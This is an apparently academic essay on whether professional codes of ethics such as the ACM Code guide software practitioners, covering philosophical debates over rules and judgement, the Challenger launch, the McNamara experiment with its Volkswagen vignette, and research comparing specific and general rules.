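Some philosophers doubt that more rules could fill such gaps. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully people codified their idea of virtue, applying the code mechanically would strike them as wrong in some cases. Rosalind Hursthouse, a virtue ethicist, denies that ethics could consist of rules that give an answer in every case and that anyone could apply correctly, whatever their character. Following Aristotle, she observes that there are young mathematical geniuses but hardly any young moral ones, which would be hard to explain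 if people could acquire moral knowledge from a rulebook.

In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan (2024) defends a precise version of this doubt, that nobody could ever finish listing the exceptions to a moral principle. None of this shows principles are useless. The reviewer of O'Neill's essays thinks McDowell rejects only algorithmic thinking, which O'Neill rejects too. Hursthouse even offers rules of her own, such as "do what is honest", which are about as general as anything in the ACM Code. She thinks they guide people who have some grasp of what honesty involves.

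Jonathan Dancy's particularism is a more radical challenge. The view it opposes goes back to W. D. Ross, who listed a handful of basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming others. For Ross, a promise always counts in favour of doing what one promised, although another duty may outweigh it. Dancy denies that reasons are so consistent. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but if you had stolen it from the library, it may be no reason at all. If the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and not in another, then the principle that it always does so is false, and someone who relies on that principle will sometimes go wrong.

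A generalist can answer that the principle should have been worded as a duty to return things to their rightful owners, to which the stolen book is no exception. Particularists reply that further exceptions will turn up, and Furlan's thesis suggests that they will keep doing so. But a provision in a code may be well worth following even if it has exceptions that nobody has listed. Nor is it clear that people would do better without principles. O'Neill notes in *Universalism in ethics* that particularists appeal to judgement alone and generalists to judgement combined with principles, and that both have found it hard to explain how judgement works. *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making* (2015) objects to particularism on empirical grounds. Such evidence matters because the manager in the lending-model case, if free to consider disclosure case by case, would probably decide that it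 wasn't needed.

Generalists have not solved their own problem of how to weigh principles against each other. Dancy argues that anyone who accepts several independent principles must in the end decide case by case which comes first. Furlan quotes Henry Richardson's complaint that weighing by intuition suffers from "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". Beauchamp, who with James Childress wrote the best-known set of principles for medical ethics, replies that leaving room for judgement is "no imperfection in principles" and that people must take responsibility for how they use them. That may be true of principles, but a developer who consults a code is already trying to take responsibility and wants help doing so. Beauchamp and Childress later turned to making their principles more specific so that fewer conflicts would arise.

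### A code as an agreement between engineers

The arguments so far treat a code as advice to one person who has to decide alone. Michael Davis thinks this misses a code's main purpose. His example in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, first published in 1991, is the night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. At a meeting he led, the company's engineers had unanimously recommended against launching because they feared the rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA wanted to launch but would not without the company's approval. Lund at first repeated his objections. Then his boss, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the next morning the shuttle broke apart soon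 after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Davis asks what was wrong with thinking like a manager, given that Lund was one. He answers that engineers have a convention among themselves that puts safety first, and the written code records it. Without such a convention, an engineer who refuses an order on purely personal grounds may lose the job to someone less scrupulous, who does the unsafe work anyway. If engineers generally keep to the same code, a replacement would refuse as well, so refusing is more effective and less risky for the engineer. The engineer can also say "as an engineer, I can't approve this", which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. In a later encyclopedia article, *Ethics and engineering*, Davis adds that the code binds even engineers who never promised to follow it, because they committed themselves to it when they claimed to be engineers.

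Lichtenberg (1996) argues in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* that people are more willing to do something when it does more good and demands less sacrifice, and that for some actions both improve if others do the same. A professional who gives up a dubious form of advertising alone loses customers to competitors and has little effect on the trade. If the whole profession gives it up, nobody is put at a disadvantage and the practice largely disappears. Lichtenberg thinks compliance has to be high enough for this to work, but not perfect.

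The Challenger story illustrates what a code is for, but it is poor evidence that codes work. Engineering codes already gave priority to public safety in 1986, and Lund still gave way. The story also shows that a convention's usefulness depends on its content. Drivers can rely on each other to keep left because everyone knows what that means, whereas a convention to drive considerately would coordinate them very little. "Safety first" is clear enough when safety conflicts with a launch schedule. But the people arguing that night also disagreed about the evidence, since the engineers had little data from cold conditions and NASA's managers found their case weak. Giving priority to safety doesn't settle which side has to prove its case. Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code comes closer to settling this because it requires a "well-founded belief" in safety, which makes a lack of data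 a reason to withhold approval.

For the same reason, the practitioner in the lending-model case can say "as a computing professional, I can't sign a report that hides this". But they cannot appeal to their profession to refuse to launch before the retraining, because a colleague could cite the same Code in favor of launching.

### Does a code replace conscience?

The philosopher John Ladd argued in 1980 that the idea of a code of ethics is confused. According to the summary in *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), Ladd held that ethics consists of deliberation and argument, while codes belong to law-making. He argued that an outside body cannot impose ethics on people, because an ethical person acts on principles they have accepted for themselves. Once the body attaches penalties to its principles, it has turned them into something like legal rules. Ladd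 also held that professionals have the same duties as everybody else rather than a special ethics of their own, so a lawyer cannot justify lying by pointing to the role.

Lichtenberg thinks that Ladd relies too much on the word "ethics". If the word is the problem, the profession can call its document a code of conduct and lose nothing important. A law against murder also restricts people's autonomy, and nobody thinks that is a good objection to it. Lichtenberg treats a code's provisions as strong reasons that other reasons can override, so a code does not require blind obedience. She suggests that someone who rejects an important provision should say so openly, much as a conscientious objector does. This seems a sufficient reply to the charge of confusion. Lund could have relied on the engineers' convention that night without giving up his autonomy. He could have endorsed the convention,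 and it would have made his earlier decision easier to defend.

Lichtenberg also explains how a code can change a person's behaviour without threats. She considers a professor who regularly makes passes at students. He may know that this is wrong and have no argument to defend it, but he has never described to himself what he is doing. A code that describes the behaviour makes this evasion harder, though Lichtenberg admits that the process is slow and sometimes fails. It works only if the description is specific. The American Medical Association's principles once condemned "sexual misconduct" without indicating what counted, so each doctor could assume that the term referred to somebody else. A later version classifies any sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship as misconduct. ACM's drafters met a similar problem in 2016, when their first draft included an instruction not to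 "discriminate unfairly". Critics saw a loophole for people who consider their own discrimination fair, and the drafters removed "unfairly".

Ladd's practical warnings are harder to dismiss than his conceptual one. He feared that codes make professionals complacent by reducing ethics to a minimum and making whatever they contain seem respectable. The summary's example is a ban on competitive bidding in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The ban presented self-interest as a matter of ethics, and the society removed it only after the US Supreme Court ruled that it violated antitrust law. Ladd also thought that codes draw attention to individual misdeeds, such as taking bribes, and away from larger questions, such as who bears the costs of a technology.

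The ban on competitive bidding was a specific rule, so anyone who wants more specific codes should take the example seriously. Whitbeck describes another specific rule, in American engineering codes, that forbade engineers to criticise each other's work. This made it difficult for the profession to police itself, and several codes now forbid only unfair criticism. Here, adding the vague word that ACM removed improved the rule. A code with only specific rules would give its readers no principle for recognising a bad one.

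### Moral problems as design problems

Whitbeck begins her own defence by complaining that philosophers, when they present cases, tend to treat a moral problem as a multiple-choice question with the possible answers already supplied. She examines a six-step method by James Childress, in which people describe the facts, identify the values at stake and the main conflict between them, determine the possible courses of action, and then choose one and defend it. Whitbeck welcomes his advice to protect as many of the values as possible. But the method doesn't cover how to come up with the courses of action, which she considers a large part of the work.

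She compares this work with engineering design, an idea from her 1996 article *Ethics as Design*. A design problem rarely has a single correct solution, but some solutions are wrong, and some acceptable ones are better than others. Designers have no algorithm for finding them, yet design is not just a matter of taste, and engineers still use requirements. A practitioner who treated the lending-model case as a choice between launching and waiting would have missed the option of having loan officers review the model's rejections.

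On this view, codes contain requirements that practitioners have learned from experience. Whitbeck illustrates this by comparing professions. The medical code forbids doctors to abandon a patient without giving enough notice for the patient to find another doctor. She found no equivalent in engineering codes, because an engineer's clients are less vulnerable. Several engineering codes forbid work outside one's competence, a rule with no exact counterpart in medical codes, perhaps because doctors learn some procedures by performing them on patients. Philosophers who derive principles without looking at practice can miss such requirements. In Whitbeck's example, they kept "do no harm" on their list of principles even though modern medicine regularly does harm, as with chemotherapy, in the hope of a much greater benefit. She argues that doctors actually follow a different norm, which is not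 to impose harms or risks that the patient has refused.

The comparison with design is the defenders' most attractive argument, but it also helps the critics. The brief for a bridge specifies the load and usually the budget, not just that the bridge should be strong, cheap and handsome. Without these figures, nobody could tell an adequate bridge from a bad one. ACM's provision on fairness has no such figure, and someone has to supply one before the practitioner can treat fairness as a design requirement.

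### If judgement does the work, what does the code add?

Critics can now turn the defenders' arguments against them. If people need judgement to apply any principle, and people with good judgement would handle the case well anyway, the code looks superfluous. Defenders cannot answer this with Kant's regress, because it is one of the premises. Nor can they answer it with the difference between standards and procedures or the doubts about codification, since all three explain why a code has to leave something to its readers.

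Two practitioners with equally good judgement may not differ much when working alone, even if only one of them has read a code. The code lists things to consider, but the other practitioner might well think of them too, and Whitbeck concedes that experienced engineers could teach many of the same norms. The list is more useful to beginners, who have not yet made the mistakes it is based on, and to people in a hurry. O'Neill's and Whitbeck's arguments therefore give a partial answer: principles narrow the options and state what a good solution must satisfy, which helps people who would otherwise have overlooked something.

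The difference is greater once the manager asks for a report without the error rates. The practitioner with a code can point to a published standard that the manager may also have accepted, and can expect colleagues to give the same answer, while the one without a code can offer only a personal opinion about honesty. Good judgement cannot replace a shared standard, because a shared standard depends on what other people have agreed to. The code may also make it harder for the practitioner to excuse an omission as tidying up the report, if a provision classifies it as concealment. So Davis and Lichtenberg answer the critics, but only for provisions that different people would read in roughly the same way. Lichtenberg says as much when she concludes that a useful code "will be detailed and specific".

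A code's wording need not provide all the guidance. Hardman and Hutchinson, in *Rules, practices and principles*, argue that principles get their meaning from the practices in which people use them. Doctors who trained in similar hospitals may understand a vague phrase similarly because they have seen similar cases. Computing professionals have far more varied backgrounds, and ACM deliberately defined the term to include students, managers and people without conventional qualifications. Two who have never worked together have less reason to expect to agree on who "the appropriate parties" are.

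## Do practitioners decide differently after reading a code?

A code could have all the uses its defenders describe and still not change what its readers do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM Code on software developers and found no evidence that it influenced their decisions. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), presents this lack of evidence as a definite finding of no influence. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect what professionals decide. The experiment was careful but small, and it can't support such a general conclusion.

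### How the experiment worked

McNamara and colleagues first interviewed a few software engineering researchers about ethical decisions in their own work. The interviews went badly, apparently because people found such decisions hard to recall or awkward to discuss face to face. The team then took 82 posts about ethics from a question-and-answer website for programmers and sorted them into six topics, such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. They used these posts and an older study of business students to prepare 21 vignettes, which are short written cases after which participants say what they would do. Nine graduate students tried out the vignettes, and the team kept 11, mostly preferring those on which the students had disagreed, because people can get easy cases right without a code.

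The participants were 63 undergraduates on a software engineering course, who received extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other half read that the backbone was the ACM Code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The students saw a late draft because ACM had not yet finished the 2018 revision. Each participant then read the vignettes in random order and, for each, chose one of two actions or "unsure".

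For each vignette, the researchers tested whether the two halves had answered differently, and they corrected for the chance that one of the 11 tests would come out significant by luck. They found no significant difference on any vignette, among either the students or the professionals. Excluding the two students who neither opened the full Code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page did not change the results. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not monitor the professionals, so some of them may have barely glanced at the Code.

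Both groups learned that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measures what the text of ACM's code adds to a one-line reminder to be ethical. That is a fair test of the critics' suspicion that a code is little more than such a reminder. But because the reminder may have some effect of its own, the experiment doesn't show how developers would behave if nobody had mentioned ethics.

### The Volkswagen vignette

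One of the vignettes resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Volkswagen had installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and kept pollution within the legal limit during them. In ordinary driving, the cars polluted more than American and international rules allowed. McNamara and colleagues cite estimates that the scandal had cost the company 30 billion dollars by 2017 and that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. They add that software engineers had raised objections with managers but did not go to the authorities.

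The team adapted the vignette from the earlier study of business students, so it predates the scandal. Participants say whether they would build software that evades a test. The published table of results labels the two answers only A and B, but A must mean "build it". Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would build the software. Only 16 of the 63 students chose something other than B, so if B meant "build it", at least three of those nineteen would have been willing to build it.

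The table below shows how many participants chose A in this vignette and in two others, both about intellectual property. In the second vignette, A means downloading company data to a personal drive to keep working at home. This situation is loosely based on a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber.

| Vignette | Students with the Code | Students without it | Professionals with the Code | Professionals without it |
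|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Company data on a personal drive | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| The other intellectual property vignette | 13 of 29 (45%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |

Two in five professionals said they would build the cheating software, and those who had seen the Code were slightly more willing. That difference is well within what chance would produce, so I doubt it means much. The overall level is more striking, because these were experienced developers, 100 of whom said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

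The result for the students who recognised the Volkswagen story looks more hopeful. None of the 19 would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 would, a statistically significant difference. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases may help. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review with the same title as the paper, takes up the suggestion and expects there to be plenty of suitable stories for teaching.

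The finding does not show that knowing the story made anyone more ethical, because the researchers assigned the Code at random but not knowledge of Volkswagen. Students who follow the news may also take more interest in ethics or read questions more carefully. The researchers also asked about news stories after the vignettes, so a student who had already refused to build the software may have been readier to mention a story that justified refusing. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned Volkswagen, although most were over 40 and many must have heard of it. The participants who mentioned it may therefore have been those who bothered to make the connection and write it down, rather than all those who knew the story. To find out whether the story itself matters, researchers would have to tell it to a random half of the participants.

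### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results, but they don't estimate how large an effect they could have overlooked. The estimate that follows is not theirs. Suppose that half of all professionals would choose action A in some vignette. Even if the Code had no effect, two random groups of 49 and 56 would rarely give exactly the same answers. The typical size of the chance difference between them, the standard error, is

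√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent level of significance. For that, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.098 ≈ 0.27.

The experiment could therefore reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more among the professionals, and about 35 points or more among the smaller groups of students. If the Code affects just one of the eleven vignettes, the correction for multiple tests raises the threshold for professionals to about 36 points.

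For the experiment to detect an effect in the Volkswagen vignette, the Code would have had to reduce the share of professionals willing to build the software from 38 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent. Few people would expect one reading of a short document to change a quarter of all decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 13 percentage points in that share to an increase of about 24, so the Code may have had a worthwhile effect that the experiment missed, no effect, or a harmful one.

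The largest gap among the professionals, 21 points, is in the last row of the table. It would be significant on its own, but it is not significant after the correction. It is probably due to chance, because the students gave almost the same answers with the Code as without it. Combining the eleven vignettes might have revealed a small effect across all of them, but the researchers would have had to decide in advance which answer the Code favours in each vignette, and they tested only whether the answers differed.

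### Two options and one reading

The format may have hidden some of the ways a code can help. Participants could only choose one of two actions or answer "unsure", which is the kind of multiple-choice format that Whitbeck complains about. About a tenth of the professionals' answers in both groups were "unsure". As McNamara and colleagues point out, decisions at work rarely have just two possible answers, and some participants may have wanted to do neither. If the Code prompted a participant to think of a third option, as the duty to disclose did in the lending-model case, the participant had no way to report it.

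Participants also only said what they would do, and people may make themselves look better than they are. Plenty of professionals admitted that they would build software to cheat a test, so the pressure to give a respectable answer can't have been overwhelming. Still, refusing on a questionnaire carries no risk, while refusing a manager may mean losing a job. The answers could therefore understate a code's effect, since it might help someone justify a refusal at work, or overstate it, since people might not refuse when their job is at risk.

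The experiment's greatest limitation is that each participant saw the Code once and alone, whereas Davis and Lichtenberg defend codes as shared conventions. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code. Reading a text that most of one's colleagues have never heard of does not create a shared convention, and participants had no colleagues to rely on in the experiment. It tested the Code as advice to an individual, where the case for codes was already weakest. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, make a related criticism of the many studies that ask students for decisions right after reading a code. They call this a rather simplistic approach to how codes influence attitudes, and think it may explain why studies of students give more negative results than studies of managers and employees.

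### What other studies have found

The experiment by McNamara and colleagues follows the design of Cleek and Leonard's earlier study, *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998). Cleek and Leonard gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. Brief, Dukerich and colleagues (1996) found a similar result among executives and financial controllers in *What's Wrong with the Treadway Commission Report?*. They gave participants hypothetical situations that involved fraudulent financial reporting. Many chose to misreport, and neither their personal values nor a code of conduct made a significant difference.

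There is less research on computing. Harrington (1996), in *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility*, asked employees who worked with information systems about abuses such as breaking into computers, writing viruses and bank fraud. Codes had little direct effect on their judgements and intentions. A person's tendency to deny responsibility for the consequences of their actions mattered more. However, McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated decisions that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. One of the six, by Dane Peterson in 2002, concerned guidelines on computer ethics.

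Kaptein and Schwartz found the same disagreement on a larger scale. They collected 79 empirical studies of company codes and sorted them by result.

| Result | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes are counterproductive | One study |

Counting studies like this is a poor way to settle the question, because a small study that misses a real effect counts as much as a large one that finds it. Kaptein and Schwartz use the table mainly to show how much the results depend on the method. In 61 per cent of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what happens in practice, and such questionnaires generally give the most favourable results. In one survey, 91 per cent of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, as one might expect,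 since they had probably helped to introduce it.

Comparisons between companies have a different problem, which is that they can't establish cause. Adams, Tashchian and Shore (2001), in *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior*, compared 465 people whose employers had a code with 301 whose employers did not. Those with a code rated their managers and colleagues as more ethical and felt more encouraged to behave well. *The effects of ethical codes on ethical perceptions of actions toward stakeholders* similarly found that professionals in firms with codes were less accepting of questionable behaviour towards most stakeholders. The codes may have caused these differences, but it is just as plausible that well-run companies both treat people decently and write codes.

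Only four of the 79 studies used reasonably objective records of conduct. The most elaborate checked 485 American manufacturers for civil actions brought by four federal agencies, and found that codes had a slight but not significant effect. These data are hard to interpret, because a company may adopt a code because it fears legal trouble. Kaptein and Schwartz prefer studies that follow an organisation over time. Their example is Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by a quarter in the six months after the airport introduced a code. This measures what people did rather than what they said, but there was no comparison with a similar airport that had no code, and careful driving is quite different from the ethical problems of software.

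Most of this research concerns company codes, which differ from professional codes such as ACM's. A company can train its staff in its code and dismiss people who break it, while ACM has no such power over most developers. Somers (2001), in *Ethical Codes of Conduct and Organizational Context*, surveyed 613 American management accountants about both company and professional codes. Those whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more likely to report it. Professional codes were not linked to differences in perceived wrongdoing or reporting. The survey can't establish cause, but it suggests that favourable results for company codes may not apply to ACM's.

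### Having a code and enforcing it

*The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which combined the numerical results of 36 studies and so could detect effects too small for any one of them to detect. It found that codes had small positive effects on individuals, averaging 0.19 standard deviations on ethical judgements, 0.28 on intentions and 0.20 on behaviour. All three were statistically significant, though the effect on judgements only barely. These figures probably overstate what codes achieve, because only 27 per cent of the studies assigned people at random to have a code or not. Most compared people whose employers already had a code with people whose employers did not, and so share the weakness of the surveys by Adams and others.

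By a standard conversion, these average effects of 0.20 to 0.28 would lower the share of professionals willing to build the cheating software by about 8 to 11 percentage points. McNamara and colleagues would have needed roughly 300 to 500 professionals in each group to detect that reliably, and they had about 50. Their null result for the ACM Code therefore doesn't contradict Schell-Busey's results. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with enough developers to find out whether the ACM Code has an effect of this size.

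In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work, treating having a code and enforcing it as separate factors. Enforcement was associated with fewer unethical choices. Having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for other features of the organisation, such as its ethical climate. This is compatible with Schell-Busey's small positive effects if companies with codes tend to be better in other ways too.

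The evidence on enforcement is limited. Schell-Busey found that enforcing a code had a positive but not statistically significant effect on individual judgements and intentions, based on only three or four studies. Schell-Busey also found a small but statistically significant association between enforcement and company behaviour, based on two studies. Kaptein and Schwartz describe a 1987 experiment in which students worked through a simulated in-tray, and codes seemed to have an effect only if sanctions came with them.

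*Good apples in good barrels* (2020) reports a later laboratory experiment in which participants read a code of conduct and then had a chance to earn extra money by acting unethically. Those who had observed strict enforcement did so less, but only if they were already fairly conscientious. People who knew of a code but nothing about its enforcement regarded it much as they would a weakly enforced one. In the ACM experiment, participants learned that a code was the "backbone" of the fictional company's culture but not what happened to employees who ignored it, and many of them may reasonably have assumed that there were no consequences.

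Besides sanctions, managers can support a code with training and an ethics office. In a 1994 survey that Kaptein and Schwartz cite, codes without other support were associated with worse perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while codes backed by training and an ethics office were associated with better ones. This was the only study in their table with a negative result. Employees may become cynical about a code that management visibly ignores. Kaptein (2009), in *Business codes and unethical behavior*, therefore examines not only whether a company has a code but also what it contains, how managers communicate it and whether they make it part of everyday work.

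### Is generality the cause?

Critics of generic codes often take the weak effects as support for their view. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of ethical advocacy among software practitioners, observes that frameworks such as the ACM Code often lack actionable guidance, which limits their influence on daily decisions. Kaptein and Schwartz mention studies of company codes that also attribute weak effects to vagueness, and they consider this explanation very plausible for codes that consist only of values. The explanation is plausible, but none of the studies described here establishes it, because none shows that replacing a vague text with a clearer one, while keeping everything else the same, strengthens a weak effect.

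McNamara and colleagues compared the ACM Code with a sentence about strong ethical standards, which is far more general than anything in the Code. If more detail always gave more guidance, the Code should have had some advantage. The Code may still be too vague for its extra detail to matter. The researchers could have tested this by dividing the vignettes into those that the Code settles and those that it leaves open. If generality were the problem, the Code should change answers only in the first set.

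The two vignettes based on well-known cases seem to belong in the first set, but they don't provide much of a test. Hardly anyone wanted to put company data on a personal drive even without the Code, so there was little room for improvement. The Volkswagen vignette left plenty of room, and the Code addresses cheating clearly by telling professionals to be honest and to respect the rules that govern their work. An article in Communications of the ACM calls the ethical and legal issues facing Volkswagen's engineers "easy to identify", and cites a commentator who used the Software Engineering Code to argue that they should have alerted outside bodies. Yet professionals who had seen the ACM Code were no less willing to build the software. This is some evidence against generality as the main explanation, but it isn't strong because the margin of error is wide.

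A few older results also count against the idea that more specific wording makes codes more effective. Harrington did not find codes written specifically for information systems much more effective than general company codes. Cleek and Leonard found small, statistically insignificant differences between the codes they tested, and concluded that a code's wording perhaps matters less than how a company communicates it.

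In a 1982 experiment by Ford and others, which Kaptein and Schwartz describe, participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report and now wanted them to sign it and destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code had no provision for such a situation, and the rest learned that it granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. Although this provision addressed the situation directly, the two groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. Ford and his colleagues inferred that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment shows only that the manager's influence was greater than the code's. That seems the better reading, since going over one's boss's head is unpleasant even with amnesty.

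Kaptein and Schwartz recommend asking participants how they understood the situation and how much weight they gave to each argument, a simple step they had not seen in any study of this kind. The 21 professionals who saw the ACM Code and still chose to build the cheating software could have had different reasons. Some may have skipped the Code, and some may have read it without connecting it with the case. Others may have understood that it required them to refuse, but expected to do what their employer wanted anyway. Clearer wording might help those who missed the connection, but it would do little for the others.

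## Do specific rules guide better than general ones?

### Experiments that vary the wording

Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, ran five studies comparing participants given a specific rule with those given a general one. General rules had some effect, but specific rules led to more ethical decisions.

Mulder and colleagues attribute the difference to rationalisation. A supplier might invite a buyer to a football match. If the employer's rule is to avoid conflicts of interest, the buyer can decide that one match won't influence a contract. A rule against accepting tickets from suppliers makes that excuse much harder to use.

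The studies also found that specific rules did not work better merely because people feared punishment more, or because they saw no clear connection between the general rule and their decision. Ruling out the second explanation matters because critics of codes tend to assume that practitioners don't know what a principle requires. People in these studies seem to have known well enough, but the general rule left them more room to excuse themselves. That fits the prediction by Gogoll and colleagues that developers will cherry-pick values. We can learn little from this about dilemmas such as the six-week launch, because researchers can only count ethical decisions in cases that have a recognisably ethical answer.

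Specific rules lost their advantage when the rule did not explicitly cover the decision. For example, a buyer who may not accept tickets from a supplier might still accept a cheap week in the supplier's holiday flat. The effect of a general rule depended less on the type of behaviour.

Mulder and colleagues found that adding a general rule to a specific one brought no further benefit. They suggest that people interpret the general rule in light of the specific one. Someone who reads "avoid conflicts of interest" just above "do not accept tickets" may conclude that the principle is only about tickets. This is awkward for the Software Engineering Code, which combines principles and clauses so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

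*Constraining temptation* (Mulder, Rink and Jordan, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined how specific and general rules reduce the effect of personal gain on unethical behaviour. Such gain matters for codes because the people who most need a rule often have something to lose by following it.

*Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees* (Hassan, Pandey and Pandey, 2020) reports the opposite result from two vignette experiments in which managers communicated ethical guidelines to their staff. Both kinds of guideline made unethical behaviour less likely, but the general ones worked better, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. In written answers from the second experiment, people with specific guidelines used the details to deny or explain away the ethical problem, while people with general guidelines recognised it and were less likely to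 play it down.

Both teams therefore think rationalisation explains their results, but they disagree about which wording encourages it. Some of this disagreement may come from how closely the rule fits the case. A rule that names the exact act leaves little to argue about, but one that names a slightly different act gives people details to use as an excuse. According to a description of Mulder's research at the University of Groningen, specific rules are clearer guidelines but leave room for self-interested rationalisation. If fit does matter, a specific rule works well only to the extent that its drafters foresaw the case.

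Whether specific rules guide better than general principles may depend partly on the reader. Herron and Gilbertson (2004), in *Ethical principles vs. ethical rules*, used the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which states its guidance both as principles and as rules. Participants decided whether to accept a questionable audit client, and whether doing so would impair their independence, which an auditor needs to judge a client's accounts fairly. The study also used participants' level of moral development to distinguish those who reason mainly from rules and those who reason mainly from principles. Participants were more likely to see a threat to their independence, and to turn the client down, when the form of the code matched the way they reasoned.

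This result seems to favour a code in both forms, since a profession contains both kinds of people. But Herron and Gilbertson's finding is about matching a reader to one form, and the result on combined rules gives some reason to doubt that readers given both would simply pick the one that suits them.

In *The Codes of Ethics for Accountants (Principles versus Rules)*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference between codes made up of principles and codes made up of rules. They surveyed 271 accounting students and ran an experiment with another sample of 146. They chose students partly because, as Herron and Gilbertson had argued, students don't already know the code in detail. Teaching the students either kind of code improved their awareness of threats to independence, their judgements and their intentions.

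These samples are larger than those in the McNamara experiment, but a difference between two versions of a code is probably harder to detect than the effect of having a code. If half of the 271 students saw each version, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 standard deviations or more, which is larger than any of Schell-Busey's average effects for having a code. The second study was more sensitive because it compared students with themselves, but both studies could still have missed an effect of the wording.

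*Is Less More?*, a field experiment on corporate anti-bribery policies, used a more realistic setting. Employees read one of several types of policy, or none, and then played a bribery game with real incentives. No type of policy improved their knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt behaviour compared with no policy, and the types did not differ in their effects. What employees believed about the rules and whether they behaved corruptly both depended on what they thought was normal. This is consistent with Davis and Lichtenberg's view that a code works through what people expect of each other.

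Across the experiments, specific rules guided people modestly better than general ones when the rule named the act in question, but not reliably better otherwise. None of the experiments involved software practitioners.

### When a rule is worth writing

Even if specific rules work better for the acts they name, a profession cannot write one for every act. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. He defines a rule as a law whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, and a standard as a law whose content a court supplies after someone has acted. For example, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide later which ones count.

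This differs somewhat from the distinction between specific rules and general principles, because Kaplow separates when someone settles the content from how finely that content distinguishes between cases. "Never deploy on a Friday", a rule familiar to many software teams, settles everything in advance but makes hardly any distinctions.

Rules can be subtler than standards in practice, although people often assume the opposite because standards allow every relevant factor to count. Kaplow points out in a later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), that considering every factor would take almost unlimited effort. Tax codes, for example, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked how much tax a person should pay. The same doubt applies to the "thoughtful consideration" that the ACM Code recommends. A developer with an hour to spare will not consider everything,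 and may well consider less than a committee that spent a month on a rule.

A rule costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to study the matter first. Afterwards it saves effort for everyone who has to apply it, including those who judge other people's conduct. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what they have to do. The drafting cost arises only once, while the savings recur with every case, so in its simplest form Kaplow's argument is that a rule pays when

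n × s > D.

Here n is the number of cases of the same kind that arise while the rule is in force, s is the average saving per case compared with a general principle, and D is the extra cost of drafting the rule.

A specific rule saves more time the more often the decision it covers comes up. Suppose a firm has 200 developers, and each decides about ten times a year whether some customer detail may go into a log, the record a program keeps of its own activity. Provision 1.6 of the ACM Code limits personal information to the minimum necessary, and working out what that means would take half an hour each time. If the firm instead adopted a rule that logs may contain a customer's internal number but no names, email addresses or account numbers, each decision would take five minutes.

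The rare decision, from the lending-model case, is whether to run a model with a known gap between groups while the team retrains it. The firm faces such a decision once every two years, and each one takes 40 hours of staff time. A rule would cut this to 10 hours but would take long to draft, because the firm would have to agree on how large a gap it tolerates, for how long and in which products.

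| | Customer details in logs | Launching before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Years before the rule needs replacing | 2 | 4 |
| Cases covered (n) | 4,000 | 2 |
| Saving per case (s) | 25 minutes | 30 hours |
| Total saving (n × s) | about 1,670 hours | 60 hours |
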